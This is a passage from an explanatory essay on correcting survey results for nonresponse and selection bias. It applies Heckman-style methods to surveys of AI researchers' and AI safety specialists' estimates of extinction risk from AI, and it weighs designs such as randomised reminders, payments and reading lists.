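| Normal model, payments only (worked above) | about $7,000 |
| Dutz and colleagues' model, 2022 | $4,171–4,376 |
| Dutz and colleagues' model, 2025 | $3,368 |
| Harris and colleagues, reminders only | $3,197 |

The same kind of normal model gives $3,197 with reminders and about $7,000 with payments. Reminders worked better because late respondents and people who never replied both earned less than early respondents. An analyst could not have told from the questionnaires which result to trust.

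With reminders, the 95% confidence intervals included the true value for five of the six outcomes. The exception was the share of people who lost their jobs, estimated at 2.6% against a true 9.1%. Early and late respondents had the same rate of 3%, so the model showed no selection to correct. The published averages may be part of the problem, since another table in the 2022 paper gives a job loss rate of 7.9% among unpaid respondents. Harris and colleagues advise particular caution with rare outcomes and bad experiences that people may not want to report.

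### Opinion polls

Pollsters usually have no official record to compare with the answers. In a 2025 paper, the political scientist Michael Bailey proposed correcting polls with randomised treatments that affect whether people respond. The pollster has to keep a record of everyone contacted, and the treatment must not change their opinions.

As in the Norwegian survey, comparing the groups shows the views of people who answer only because of the treatment. But if only 6% answer a poll even with the treatment, the other 94% might resemble those people, the people who would answer anyway, or neither. Bailey's estimator is doubly robust, meaning it combines a model of who responds with a model of the answers and works if either is right.

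In 2010, the political scientist Michael Peress proposed a method that requires no experiment. It uses interviewers' ratings of how cooperative each respondent was, on the assumption that, among respondents, the reluctant ones are most like the people who refused. His method handled only yes-or-no answers. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026) extended it to ordered answers, such as five levels of satisfaction, in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*.

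The extended model places everyone on a single scale of reluctance, with respondents on the first few steps according to their ratings and nonrespondents on the last. If answers change steadily across the respondents' steps, the model extends that trend to nonrespondents using a joint normal distribution. The analyst needs the ratings, the overall response rate and the population shares of demographic groups, but no individual records of nonrespondents. An excluded variable can make the estimate more precise but isn't required.

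Lafférs and colleagues applied the method to the 2024 American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, assuming that 65% of those invited had not replied. They had no suitable interviewer ratings, so they used respondents' own ratings of the interview. People who disliked the interview were less satisfied with their lives, and rho was 0.47. The correction raised the share who were not at all satisfied from 2% to 15%, and cut the share in the most satisfied category from 19% to 9%. It changed the estimates for views of the national economy much less, and those for views of the death penalty hardly at all.

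The life satisfaction result depends on what a low interview rating means. Unhappy people may rate the interview badly because they are unhappy, even if they were no more likely than anyone else to refuse it. The model would then treat a link between life satisfaction and interview ratings as evidence about the missing 65%. Lafférs and colleagues use the figure to illustrate how sensitive the answer is, and call for further investigation.

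The single scale of reluctance, which runs from friendly to hostile, also has the weakness revealed by the Norwegian survey. It has no place for a person who never opened the invitation. A critic of AI who completed the questionnaire and then complained about it might be a fair stand-in for Hubert Dreyfus, who would fit at the hostile end, but not for a researcher whose spam filter caught the email.

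## Surveys of AI conference authors: correcting for who answers

AI Impacts knows whom it invited, as Statistics Norway did, but it has no official record of what nonrespondents believe. Katja Grace, who leads the project, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. Critics say that researchers worried about AI were more likely to answer, and she has replied in detail. Neither side has had a randomised experiment to support its case.

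### Four surveys in eight years

For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to around 20,000 people. It announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50.

In every round, AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 it has also asked how likely AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species.

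| Survey | People in the results | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 5% | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | – | 10% |

The last column gives the answers to the most general version of the extinction question. The median answer to a version about losing control of AI systems was 10% in both 2022 and 2023.

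*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mean chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of people who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5% because so many people answer in round numbers that the middle answer can stay on one of them while other answers change.

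AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. They removed the people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The mean answer to the general extinction question was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

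The removals came to 23% of the replies, so the invitation list included people outside the target population. If the same share of nonrespondents were on the list by mistake, about 10% of the genuine authors replied. If people who didn't belong were less likely to reply, they made up more than 23% of the list, and the response rate among genuine authors was above 10%. A Heckman correction has to account for this because its selection equation should describe only people in the target population.

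The organisers also think that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The missing researchers were never invited, so a correction for nonresponse would not account for their absence.

### How strong would the bias have to be?

In the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a participant writing as lilly made the main case that nonresponse biased the results. Lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered it differently. Respondents may also earn less than nonrespondents, work more often in universities and know earlier AI Impacts surveys better. Lilly added that some medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%.

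The journals' rule is a sensible precaution, but the error also depends on how much nonrespondents differ from respondents. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked through an example in the same discussion. About 40% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. If such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be only about 20%. He thought a threefold difference implausible, given that the invitation was about progress in AI, and would have been surprised by a twofold one. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. A difference of that size would put the true share at about 30% or 50%, depending on its direction.

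Christiano said he knew of no literature that would help him estimate the effect, but the cases in the earlier sections give some idea of its size. Under the joint normal model, with 15% replying, his threefold difference corresponds to a rho of about 0.44 and the 1.5-fold difference to about 0.16. In Michigan, where students decided whether to take a college entrance exam partly based on how well they expected to do, rho was about 0.4. A threefold difference would therefore mean that opinions about AI risk affect replies to a vaguely worded email about as strongly as academic ability affected that decision. That seems too strong, though the Norwegian survey was also only vaguely linked to its respondents' earnings and still overstated them by almost a fifth.

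A much smaller difference would be enough to change the best-known result, that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance of disaster. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 42% put it lower. If a little over 51% of nonrespondents would have put it lower, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. This would happen if researchers who put the chance at 5% or more were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, which is within the range that Christiano considered ordinary. The median might then be 3% or 4%, which would still suggest that many researchers take the risk seriously.

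Another survey gives some reason to suspect such a difference. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 took part, and Grace and colleagues report that their median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI Impacts got a median of 5% from authors at the same two conferences in both 2016 and 2022. Its surveys may have attracted more worried people, but the questionnaires also differed in length, question order and what people read before this question.

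Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected instead to the framing of the extinction questions. Correcting for selection can't remove this kind of error, because a leading question distorts the answers of the people who do reply. The error could be large. Grace cites a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which respondents saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million. She replies that nobody else seems to have found such an effect, and that it isn't clear which set of answers is more reliable. She adds that someone who means one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally type 0% or 1%, not 5%.

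### Grace's replies

AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitation, and Grace argues that most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. The invitation linked to earlier surveys, but those pages don't emphasise the subject. Some people may have recognised Grace's name. Four respondents mentioned her name in their written comments in 2024, and two of them said they knew of her.

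About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Those who left could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Since 15% of those contacted took part, about 18% must have looked at the questions. The other 82% or so never saw one, so they did not stay away because they objected to the extinction question.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but researchers can still tell from a vague invitation what the survey is about. One who considers predictions about "the future of AI progress" a waste of time may decline, and may well think the same of talk of extinction. An engineer who is excited about the future of AI may be keen to take part and give a low estimate. The vague wording removes one reason for selection but leaves others, which could push the average estimate either way.

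Grace also points out that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page. In her most pessimistic case, the missing 5% were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the second extinction question, but the median would still be 5%.

She also concludes from this that not many people stayed away because they expected questions about extinction. If they had, others should have left when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. People who reach the questions have already decided to give their time and will get $50 for finishing, so someone who finds the subject silly may finish the survey but would not have started it if the invitation had mentioned extinction. The low dropout rate is also uninformative about people who ignored the email for other reasons connected with their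 opinions.

Her strongest argument uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. 10.3% answered "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. She treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

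The figures support Grace's claim that committed worriers do not produce the median. Even if all of the 10.3% had put an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, 53% of the remaining respondents would have done so too. But the comparison includes only people who replied. Among researchers who have thought little about AI risk, those who are generally gloomy about technology may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. If so, the median for respondents who had thought little would also be too high, and it could easily match the median for everyone. In Heckman's terms, Grace has removed selection on one recorded trait, but the unrecorded causes of replying and of worrying can still be related.

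Two groups could also have the same median and quite different opinions, so comparing medians may miss real differences. The median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023 while the mean fell by a third. AI Impacts reports that people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave similar and somewhat higher answers than the others.

### Asking the people who did not reply

In 2024 the organisers included a link that let people say why they did not want to take part. Twelve of the tens of thousands of people contacted used it. Two of them objected, among other reasons, to what such research might lead to. One was concerned about advocacy for slowing AI progress, and the other thought long-term risks took attention away from systemic problems. Grace says the poll suggests that something like 10% of nonrespondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high.

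Even at 10%, refusals of this kind would not move the median. If all of those people would have given less than 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, 47% of the whole list would have given less than 5%. But the twelve people chose to explain themselves, so they are a selected group, and "I don't have time" can also reflect an opinion. Grace notes that a more worried person might have found the time.

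Müller and Bostrom's follow-up had a better design because they picked 28 nonrespondents at random, but only three replied. If answers to a question about risk have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the average of three answers has a standard error of 1.15. An average of 5% would then be compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.5% to 34%, even if the three were typical of the 28.

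A surveyor can also compare the traits of respondents and nonrespondents. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked up details about many nonrespondents. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their undergraduate study in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would make the survey's risk estimate too low.

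Another participant in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Joshua Blake, called for the organisers to weight the answers. He expected this to change little except to widen the spread of opinion, because women were more uncertain and less likely to respond. A rough calculation also suggests a small effect on the average. If women are 10% of the authors and reply at 66% of the average rate, they make up 6.6% of respondents. Even if their average estimate were ten percentage points lower than men's, weighting them up to 10% would lower the overall average by only about a third of a point.

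Weighting on five recorded traits also hardly changed the results of *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. But weighting by gender or citations can correct for how worried people already were only to the extent that those traits predict worry. In the Norwegian survey, weighting removed about half of the error in earnings, but age and schooling predict earnings much better than they predict opinions about AI.

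### What a Heckman correction could use

The invitation list includes the nonrespondents, apart from the errors found in 2024, so an analyst can fit the selection equation. The 2023 survey also has details about many of the nonrespondents. The correction still lacks an excluded variable.

Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations. Some invitations named Oxford University or its Future of Humanity Institute, others named AI Impacts or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, and others named no organization. She was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent successive small batches, changed other parts of the email at the same time and favored the versions that seemed promising. She says it was not a careful experiment. An analyst could not tell whether a difference between two batches came from the logo, the wording,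 the date or chance.

The logos also made almost no difference. Every combination Grace tried brought in 8 to 9% of people before the reminders. Grace uses this as evidence that respondents were not reacting to names they associated with AI safety. It is some evidence, but a logo could attract worried people and put off as many sceptics, which would change the answers but not the response rate. Comparing the risk estimates by logo would be a better test. Either way, the logos are a poor excluded variable for a Heckman correction, because such a variable has to change how many people reply.

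Grace's experience with payments is similar. When lilly suggested paying people $100, Grace replied that AI Impacts had already tried this and that, if anything, the response rate fell. Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the payments were assigned at random, this would be the design Statistics Norway used.

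Reminders raised the response rate in 2022 from 8 or 9% to about 17%, but they went to everyone, so there is no comparison group. An analyst with the dates of the emails and replies could compare early and late respondents using the method of Harris and colleagues, as long as opinions held steady in the meantime. That assumption is easier to accept for the 2023 survey, which was open for less than three weeks.

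The fall in the response rate between 2023 and 2024 is not a usable excluded variable either, because researchers may have changed their minds over those fourteen months. We can still use the normal model to check whether the fall might explain why the median doubled. When the response rate drops from 15% to 10%, the inverse Mills ratio rises from 1.55 to 1.76. The median's rise from 5% to 10% is a change of 0.75 in log-odds. If we treat the medians as averages in log-odds, selection could account for the whole change only if ρσ, the coefficient on the ratio, were about 3.7. That would require a ρ above 0.9 and imply that the average author puts the risk at about 0.02%. Differences in who replied may explain some of the increase, but hardly all of it.

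### Two arms of 10,000

AI Impacts could create its own excluded variable by withholding reminders from a random half of the authors it invites. Suppose it invites 20,000 authors, sending 10,000 a single invitation and the other 10,000 the usual reminders as well. If the response rates match those of 2022, 800 people (8%) in the first group and 1,700 (17%) in the second will reply. That is about 900 fewer replies than if everyone received reminders.

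The inverse Mills ratio is 1.858 at a response rate of 8% and 1.489 at 17%. Suppose that the average estimate, converted back from log-odds, is 11.8% among the people who reply without a reminder and 10.0% in the arm with reminders. In log-odds, these are −2.015 and −2.200. As in the childcare example, there are two equations:

−2.015 = μ + 1.858ρσ

−2.200 = μ + 1.489ρσ

The difference of 0.185 gives a ρσ of 0.50, so μ is −2.200 − 1.489 × 0.50, or −2.94. The corrected estimate for all 20,000 authors is 5%, half of either respondent group's estimate. This correction is based on a difference of less than two percentage points between the arms.

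To estimate how precise that 5% is, we can assume that individual estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. This round figure is not far from the standard deviation of about 1.6 implied by the shares of people in the 2024 results who gave at least 10% and at least 25%. The standard error of the average is then 2/√800 = 0.071 for 800 people and 0.049 for 1,700 people.

Both are small, but the correction magnifies them. Solving the two equations in general gives

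μ = 5.03 × (average with reminders) − 4.03 × (average without reminders)

Both multipliers have the difference between the two Mills ratios, 0.37, as their denominator, so they grow as the response rates get closer together. The standard error of μ is

√( (5.03 × 0.049)² + (4.03 × 0.071)² ) ≈ 0.375

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.735 in log-odds, in each direction, so the corrected estimate of 5% has an interval of roughly 2.5% to 10%. Averaging all 2,500 replies without correction would give an estimate of 10.5%, with a much narrower interval of 9.8% to 11.3% that does not contain the true figure in this example.

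In the logo trials, the precision of the correction depends heavily on the gap between response rates. If two logos had drawn response rates of 8% and 9% from two random arms of the same size, the inverse Mills ratios would differ by only 0.054. The corrected estimate would have a standard error of 3.3 in log-odds, so an estimate of 5% would have a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 97%.

To halve the standard error, AI Impacts would need four times as many people, but 20,000 is already about everyone it could contact at six venues. Dividing the list unequally would make almost no difference. A stronger incentive would help much more. If it raised the second arm's response rate from 17% to 30%, the standard error would fall to 0.15, and the interval around 5% would be 3.8% to 6.6%.

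The calculation assumes that reminders affect the answers only by changing who replies. If receiving several emails raised people's estimates by only 0.1 in log-odds, for example from 10% to 10.9%, the corrected figure would be 8% instead of 5%. An effect of the same size in the other direction would make it 3.1%. A sample of this size could not reveal such an effect, because any difference between the arms would look like selection. The organisers could reduce the danger by keeping the reminders short and free of content, but they would still have to argue that the effect is zero.

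Rounding causes another problem. Most people type 5% or 10%, so the median might well be 10% in both arms even if the averages differ as they do in the example. The analyst would have to compare average log-odds, and would first have to decide how to handle answers of 0%. Even if the analyst replaces 0% with 0.1% in both arms, the size of the difference between the arms will depend on that replacement value if reluctant respondents enter 0% more often.

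The interval also assumes the normal curve is correct. With response rates of 8% and 17%, more than four-fifths of the authors would not reply in either arm. The estimate for them is an extrapolation, and the 0.375 does not include the uncertainty this adds.

### Fewer people, pursued harder

Lilly proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 authors and paying them more, instead of writing to everyone. The Mills ratio is a reason to make the sample even smaller and the payment even higher. Suppose AI Impacts chooses 400 authors at random, offers each $500, telephones those who don't answer and gets replies from 60%. The ratio at that response rate is 0.64. AI Impacts then combines these 240 replies with the 800 from the single-invitation arm.

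The average of 240 people has a standard error of 0.129, much larger than the standard error for the 1,700 people in the reminder arm. But the two ratios now differ by 1.21 instead of 0.37, so the correction magnifies the errors far less. The corrected average has a standard error of 0.20, and the interval around 5% is 3.4% to 7.2%. The payments would total $160,000, with $120,000 for the 240 people and $40,000 for the other 800 at the usual $50, compared with about $139,000 for the 2,778 respondents in 2023.

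This design would also rely less on the shape of the normal curve, because 40% of the small group would be missing instead of 83%. The money or telephone calls might still affect the answers, and the design fails if the response rate can't reach 60%. The evidence on that is discouraging. AI Impacts got no more responses by doubling its payment to $100, Müller and Bostrom's personal emails brought in three of 28 people, and academics in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* rarely answered even with two incentives and two reminders. None of these organisers offered close to $500, though, and AI Impacts could first test that payment on 50 randomly chosen authors for at most $25,000.

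## Surveys of AI safety specialists: correcting for who enters the field

Even if every AI safety specialist answered a survey, most of the selection would remain, because it happened years earlier, when people chose their careers.

### Three surveys of specialists

In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university institutes or Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. Forty-four (38%) replied. The first question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. The second was how likely this was to happen because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and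 40%.

The figures depended on which specialists replied. Of the 27 who named an employer, five worked at MIRI. Those five gave an average answer of 80% to the second question, while those who named another employer averaged 28%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses a slightly earlier survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at many of the same organisations and several others, and 75 replied. Their median estimate of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. These figures are lower than those from 2021, although the question also covered deliberate misuse of AI and so should have drawn higher estimates from the same people. The difference may be partly because only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, and partly because the form offered fourteen choices below 10% and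 only two above 90%.

The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median of the 59 answers that people agreed to make public was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some respondents doubted that disempowerment would always be a catastrophe.

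The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. One critic said that the guest list favoured a single school of thought, which he estimated made up about 30% of the thinking about such risks. That kind of selection need not raise the average estimate. Another critic listed groups the guest list might have missed, including MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who would presumably have given high estimates, and academic machine learning researchers, who might have given low ones.

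*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, has the same limitation. Everyone the interviewer approached was "at least somewhat bought into the idea" that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available.

### Before any invitation

Suppose 10,000 students read the case for AI risk, and afterwards 8,000 of them put the risk at 1%, 1,500 at 10% and 500 at 50%. If one in a thousand of the first group, one in a hundred of the second and one in ten of the third go to work on AI safety, the field gains 8 + 15 + 50 = 73 people. The median student puts the risk at 1%, while the median specialist puts it at 50%.

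Heckman's method requires records of the people who did not enter the field, and no list of them exists. A researcher could list everyone with a degree in computer science, everyone who has taken a course in machine learning, or everyone who has read a book on AI risk. If the field has 1,000 people and the list has 100,000, then 1% entered and the inverse Mills ratio is 2.67. If the list has a million, 0.1% entered and the ratio is 3.37. With a ρσ of 1, the correction is 0.7 log-odds larger for the longer list, which makes the estimated odds of catastrophe half what they would be with the shorter one.

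The missing outcome also differs from the earnings of the Norwegians who didn't reply, because people who never studied AI risk have no informed opinion to recover. The analyst would be estimating what they would think if they had worked on it for several years.

### Belief in the selection equation

Let b be a person's belief about AI risk, in log-odds, when they choose a career. It depends on recorded traits and on everything else:

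b = xβ + u

If belief itself draws people into the field, it belongs in the selection equation:

s = zγ + δb + v

The person enters the field if s is above zero. The coefficient δ measures how strongly belief affects that choice, and v now stands for unrecorded causes unrelated to belief, such as a partner's job. Suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier calculations, and δ is 0.25. If one in a thousand people who put the risk at 5% enter the field, about nine in a thousand similar people who put it at 50% do.

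Heckman's selection equation for married women has no such term. Gautier describes models of this type as ones in which the selection equation leaves the outcome out, and the two are linked only through unobserved causes. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the wage is part of the decision to work, as d'Haultfoeuille (2008), in *A New Instrumental Method for Dealing with Endogenous Selection*, points out. The wage disappears from the written equation because the analyst can replace it with its causes. The same step works for belief:

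s = zγ + δxβ + (δu + v)

This has the same form as Heckman's model, with δu + v as the unrecorded cause of entry. When δ is 0.25 and the standard deviation of u is 2, the correlation between δu + v and u is 0.5/√1.25, or 0.45, about the same as the ρ in Michigan.

Surveys of AI safety specialists differ from wage studies in what can serve as an excluded variable. The variable has to change zγ, the part of the decision unrelated to belief, without changing b. Free childcare can do that in a wage study because employers don't base pay on it. But most things that bring people into AI safety work at least partly by persuading them that the risk is serious. D'Haultfoeuille warns that the usual method is likely to fail when the outcome directly drives selection.

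Working in the field also changes opinions. A survey records

y = b + τ

where τ is the change since the person chose the career. The average among specialists is therefore the population's average starting belief, plus an excess due to selection, plus the average τ among those who entered. Correcting for entry removes only the excess. To find what outsiders would think after the same training, the analyst also needs the τ that they would have had, which may be smaller if people who seek out the arguments are the easiest to persuade.

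The 2020 survey provides a little evidence about τ, as 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for one well-known scenario since their first year in the field. In this scenario, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The organisers cautioned that respondents may simply have come to think that other disasters would happen first. The figure also leaves out anyone whose estimate fell so far that they left the field.

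### Hubs, budgets, visas and salaries

Lee and Liu note that credible excluded variables are hard to find even in ordinary labour economics. They cite Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment in which John DiNardo and colleagues created such a variable by randomly assigning participants to different intensities of follow-up. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to careers, so most candidate variables for AI safety come from chance circumstances.

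Living near a research hub, such as Berkeley or Oxford, probably makes entry easier, because people can take an internship or meet an employer without moving. An analyst would have to use the address at, say, age 15, since worried adults choose to move to hubs. Unlike living near a test centre in Michigan, growing up near a hub can affect the outcome directly, because people hear the arguments from neighbours, teachers and friends. Parents in university towns also differ from other parents. Even without these problems, the comparison would describe only people whose decision to enter depends on distance. They are probably moderately interested, because the most worried would move anyway and the unconcerned would not enter even if they lived nearby.

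Grant budgets limit how many people the field can pay, and they can be cut for reasons unrelated to the strength of the arguments. In November 2022, for example, the field lost one of its large sources of money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. But a budget change usually affects everyone choosing a career that year, so the analyst has to compare entrants from different years, and general opinion also changes over time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the FTX bankruptcy, and the AI Impacts median for extinction or disempowerment doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Budgets also pay for courses and public outreach, which change beliefs. They may have little effect on entry at the moment, because participants at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that the field is short of talent, not money. At best, an analyst could use a budget cut to learn about the people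 whom funders rank lowest among those they still hire.

Visa rules are more promising. The United States long allotted many of its skilled-worker visas by lottery, and a lottery's result cannot depend on what someone thinks about AI. But people enter the lottery after an employer has offered them a job, so most have already chosen the field, and those who lose may do the same work from another country. A rule that bars a whole nationality from a country would affect earlier choices, but estimates based on it would describe only that nationality, whose opinions may differ from other people's, as those of Asian-educated authors did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Moving abroad also changes whom a person talks to, so a visa may affect τ even if it does not affect b.

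High salaries elsewhere draw engineers away from AI safety, and the offers themselves don't give them a reason to change their minds about catastrophe. But pay for machine learning skills rises when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when people revise their opinions about it. The best offers also go to particular kinds of engineers, who may think differently about AI from the start. Pay differences between cities for jobs unrelated to AI would avoid some of these problems, but would affect fewer people's decisions to enter the field. Someone who sees a 60% chance of disaster may not be swayed by a bank's salary, so comparisons based on pay, like those based on distance, mostly describe people with moderate estimates of the risk.

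### Fellowships, student groups and talks

Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, which pay them to spend a few months on a research project. Applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff should be much alike, and admission probably has a large effect on whether someone stays in the field. But a fellowship very likely also changes fellows' opinions, since they spend it reading about AI risk among people who are worried about it. One respondent to the summit survey complained that most fellowships work as internships for the AI companies, so the analyst would also have to decide whether a fellow who joins an AI company has entered AI safety. The comparison includes only people interested enough to apply, so it provides no evidence about computer scientists who never considered the field.

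The same problem is clearer with joining a student group or attending a talk, because the organisers want to change what people believe. Two studies give some evidence on whether they succeed.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and MIRI president Nate Soares, reports a poll of the audience at an event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his co-written book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed counterarguments with Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same anonymous poll before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised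 their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Answer rose | Answer fell | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' answers changed most, which is a problem for using a talk as the excluded variable, because newcomers are the people a talk might bring into the field. The study has no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people answered the second poll straight after hearing one of the authors argue for a high number, so some may have felt they ought to agree with him. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, so people who were impressed by it may have underrated what they already knew. They also didn't follow anyone up, so the change may not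 have lasted a week, let alone until someone chose a career.

The audience was also self-selected. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In polls with identical wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Selection into a career in AI safety is probably stronger than selection into the audience of an evening lecture.

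*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), the second study, reports a survey emailed to about 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, of whom 111 responded. Field asked how well they knew several AI safety ideas, including instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

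Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation would look the same if worried people read more about safety. At −0.23, it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Part of the correlation may come from the few safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms because of their work and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. Most of them came from the fellowship at which Field did the study.

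He also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. The reading took under five minutes. Only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

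The two results are compatible, since an hour with a persuasive speaker is a stronger influence than a few paragraphs of text, and Field's readers had not chosen the subject. Together they suggest that exposure can shift opinion among people who seek it out, but that small amounts have little effect on experts who don't. A Heckman correction requires the shift in opinion to be close to zero, which neither study can establish.

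### When almost nobody enters

Because so few people enter AI safety, the correction requires a long extrapolation, and even a small difference in opinion can change the result substantially. Suppose an ideal excluded variable doubles entry, so that 1% of one group of 5,000 students and 2% of an otherwise identical group go into the field. The groups would produce 50 and 100 specialists, with inverse Mills ratios of 2.67 and 2.42. The analyst would observe how opinions change as the ratio falls by 0.24, then have to extrapolate about ten times as far to reach zero, where everyone enters.

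Solving the two equations, as in the example with reminders, gives

μ = 10.9 × (average in the 2% group) − 9.9 × (average in the 1% group)

If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the standard error of μ is about 3.6. A corrected estimate of 5% would have a 95% interval from 0.005% to 98%. The analyst would need about 900,000 students to match the precision of the reminder experiment on conference authors.

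Suppose the variable was a talk that raised beliefs by as much as the Harvard event did. The Harvard rise, from 50.5% to 56.9%, is about 0.26 in log-odds. Multiplying that by 10.9 adds 2.8 to the corrected average in log-odds. If the true average were 5%, the corrected figure would be 47%.

Identification at infinity would avoid the extrapolation, but it requires a group in which nearly all potential entrants join the field, and no visa, salary or fellowship comes close to achieving that.

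*Another Look at the Identification at Infinity of Sample Selection Models* (D'Haultfoeuille and Maurel, 2009) avoids part of the problem by using extreme outcomes instead of extreme chances of entry. If belief drives entry strongly enough, other traits should stop affecting entry among people who are almost certain of disaster. A man and a woman who both put the risk at 99%, for example, would be equally likely to enter the field. An analyst could then work out how much men's and women's opinions differ in the whole population by comparing how quickly the highest risk estimates thin out among male and female specialists. The method needs no excluded variable, and the data can contradict its main assumption. But it identifies only differences between groups, not the overall average, because nobody's chance of entry is close to one.

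### A variable that changes belief

D'Haultfoeuille proposes using a variable that affects belief and affects entry only through belief, whereas the usual exclusion restriction requires one that affects entry but not belief. Two people with the same belief must be equally likely to enter, whatever the value of the variable. One of his examples is a survey question about drug use, which people may refuse to answer because they take drugs. Local drug prices affect how many people take drugs but are unlikely to affect whether a drug user answers.

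Suppose a university randomly assigns each student in a compulsory course one of two reading lists, with 10,000 students on each. Some years later, an analyst counts the students who went into AI safety and asks each of them whether they were worried about AI when they chose the job.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
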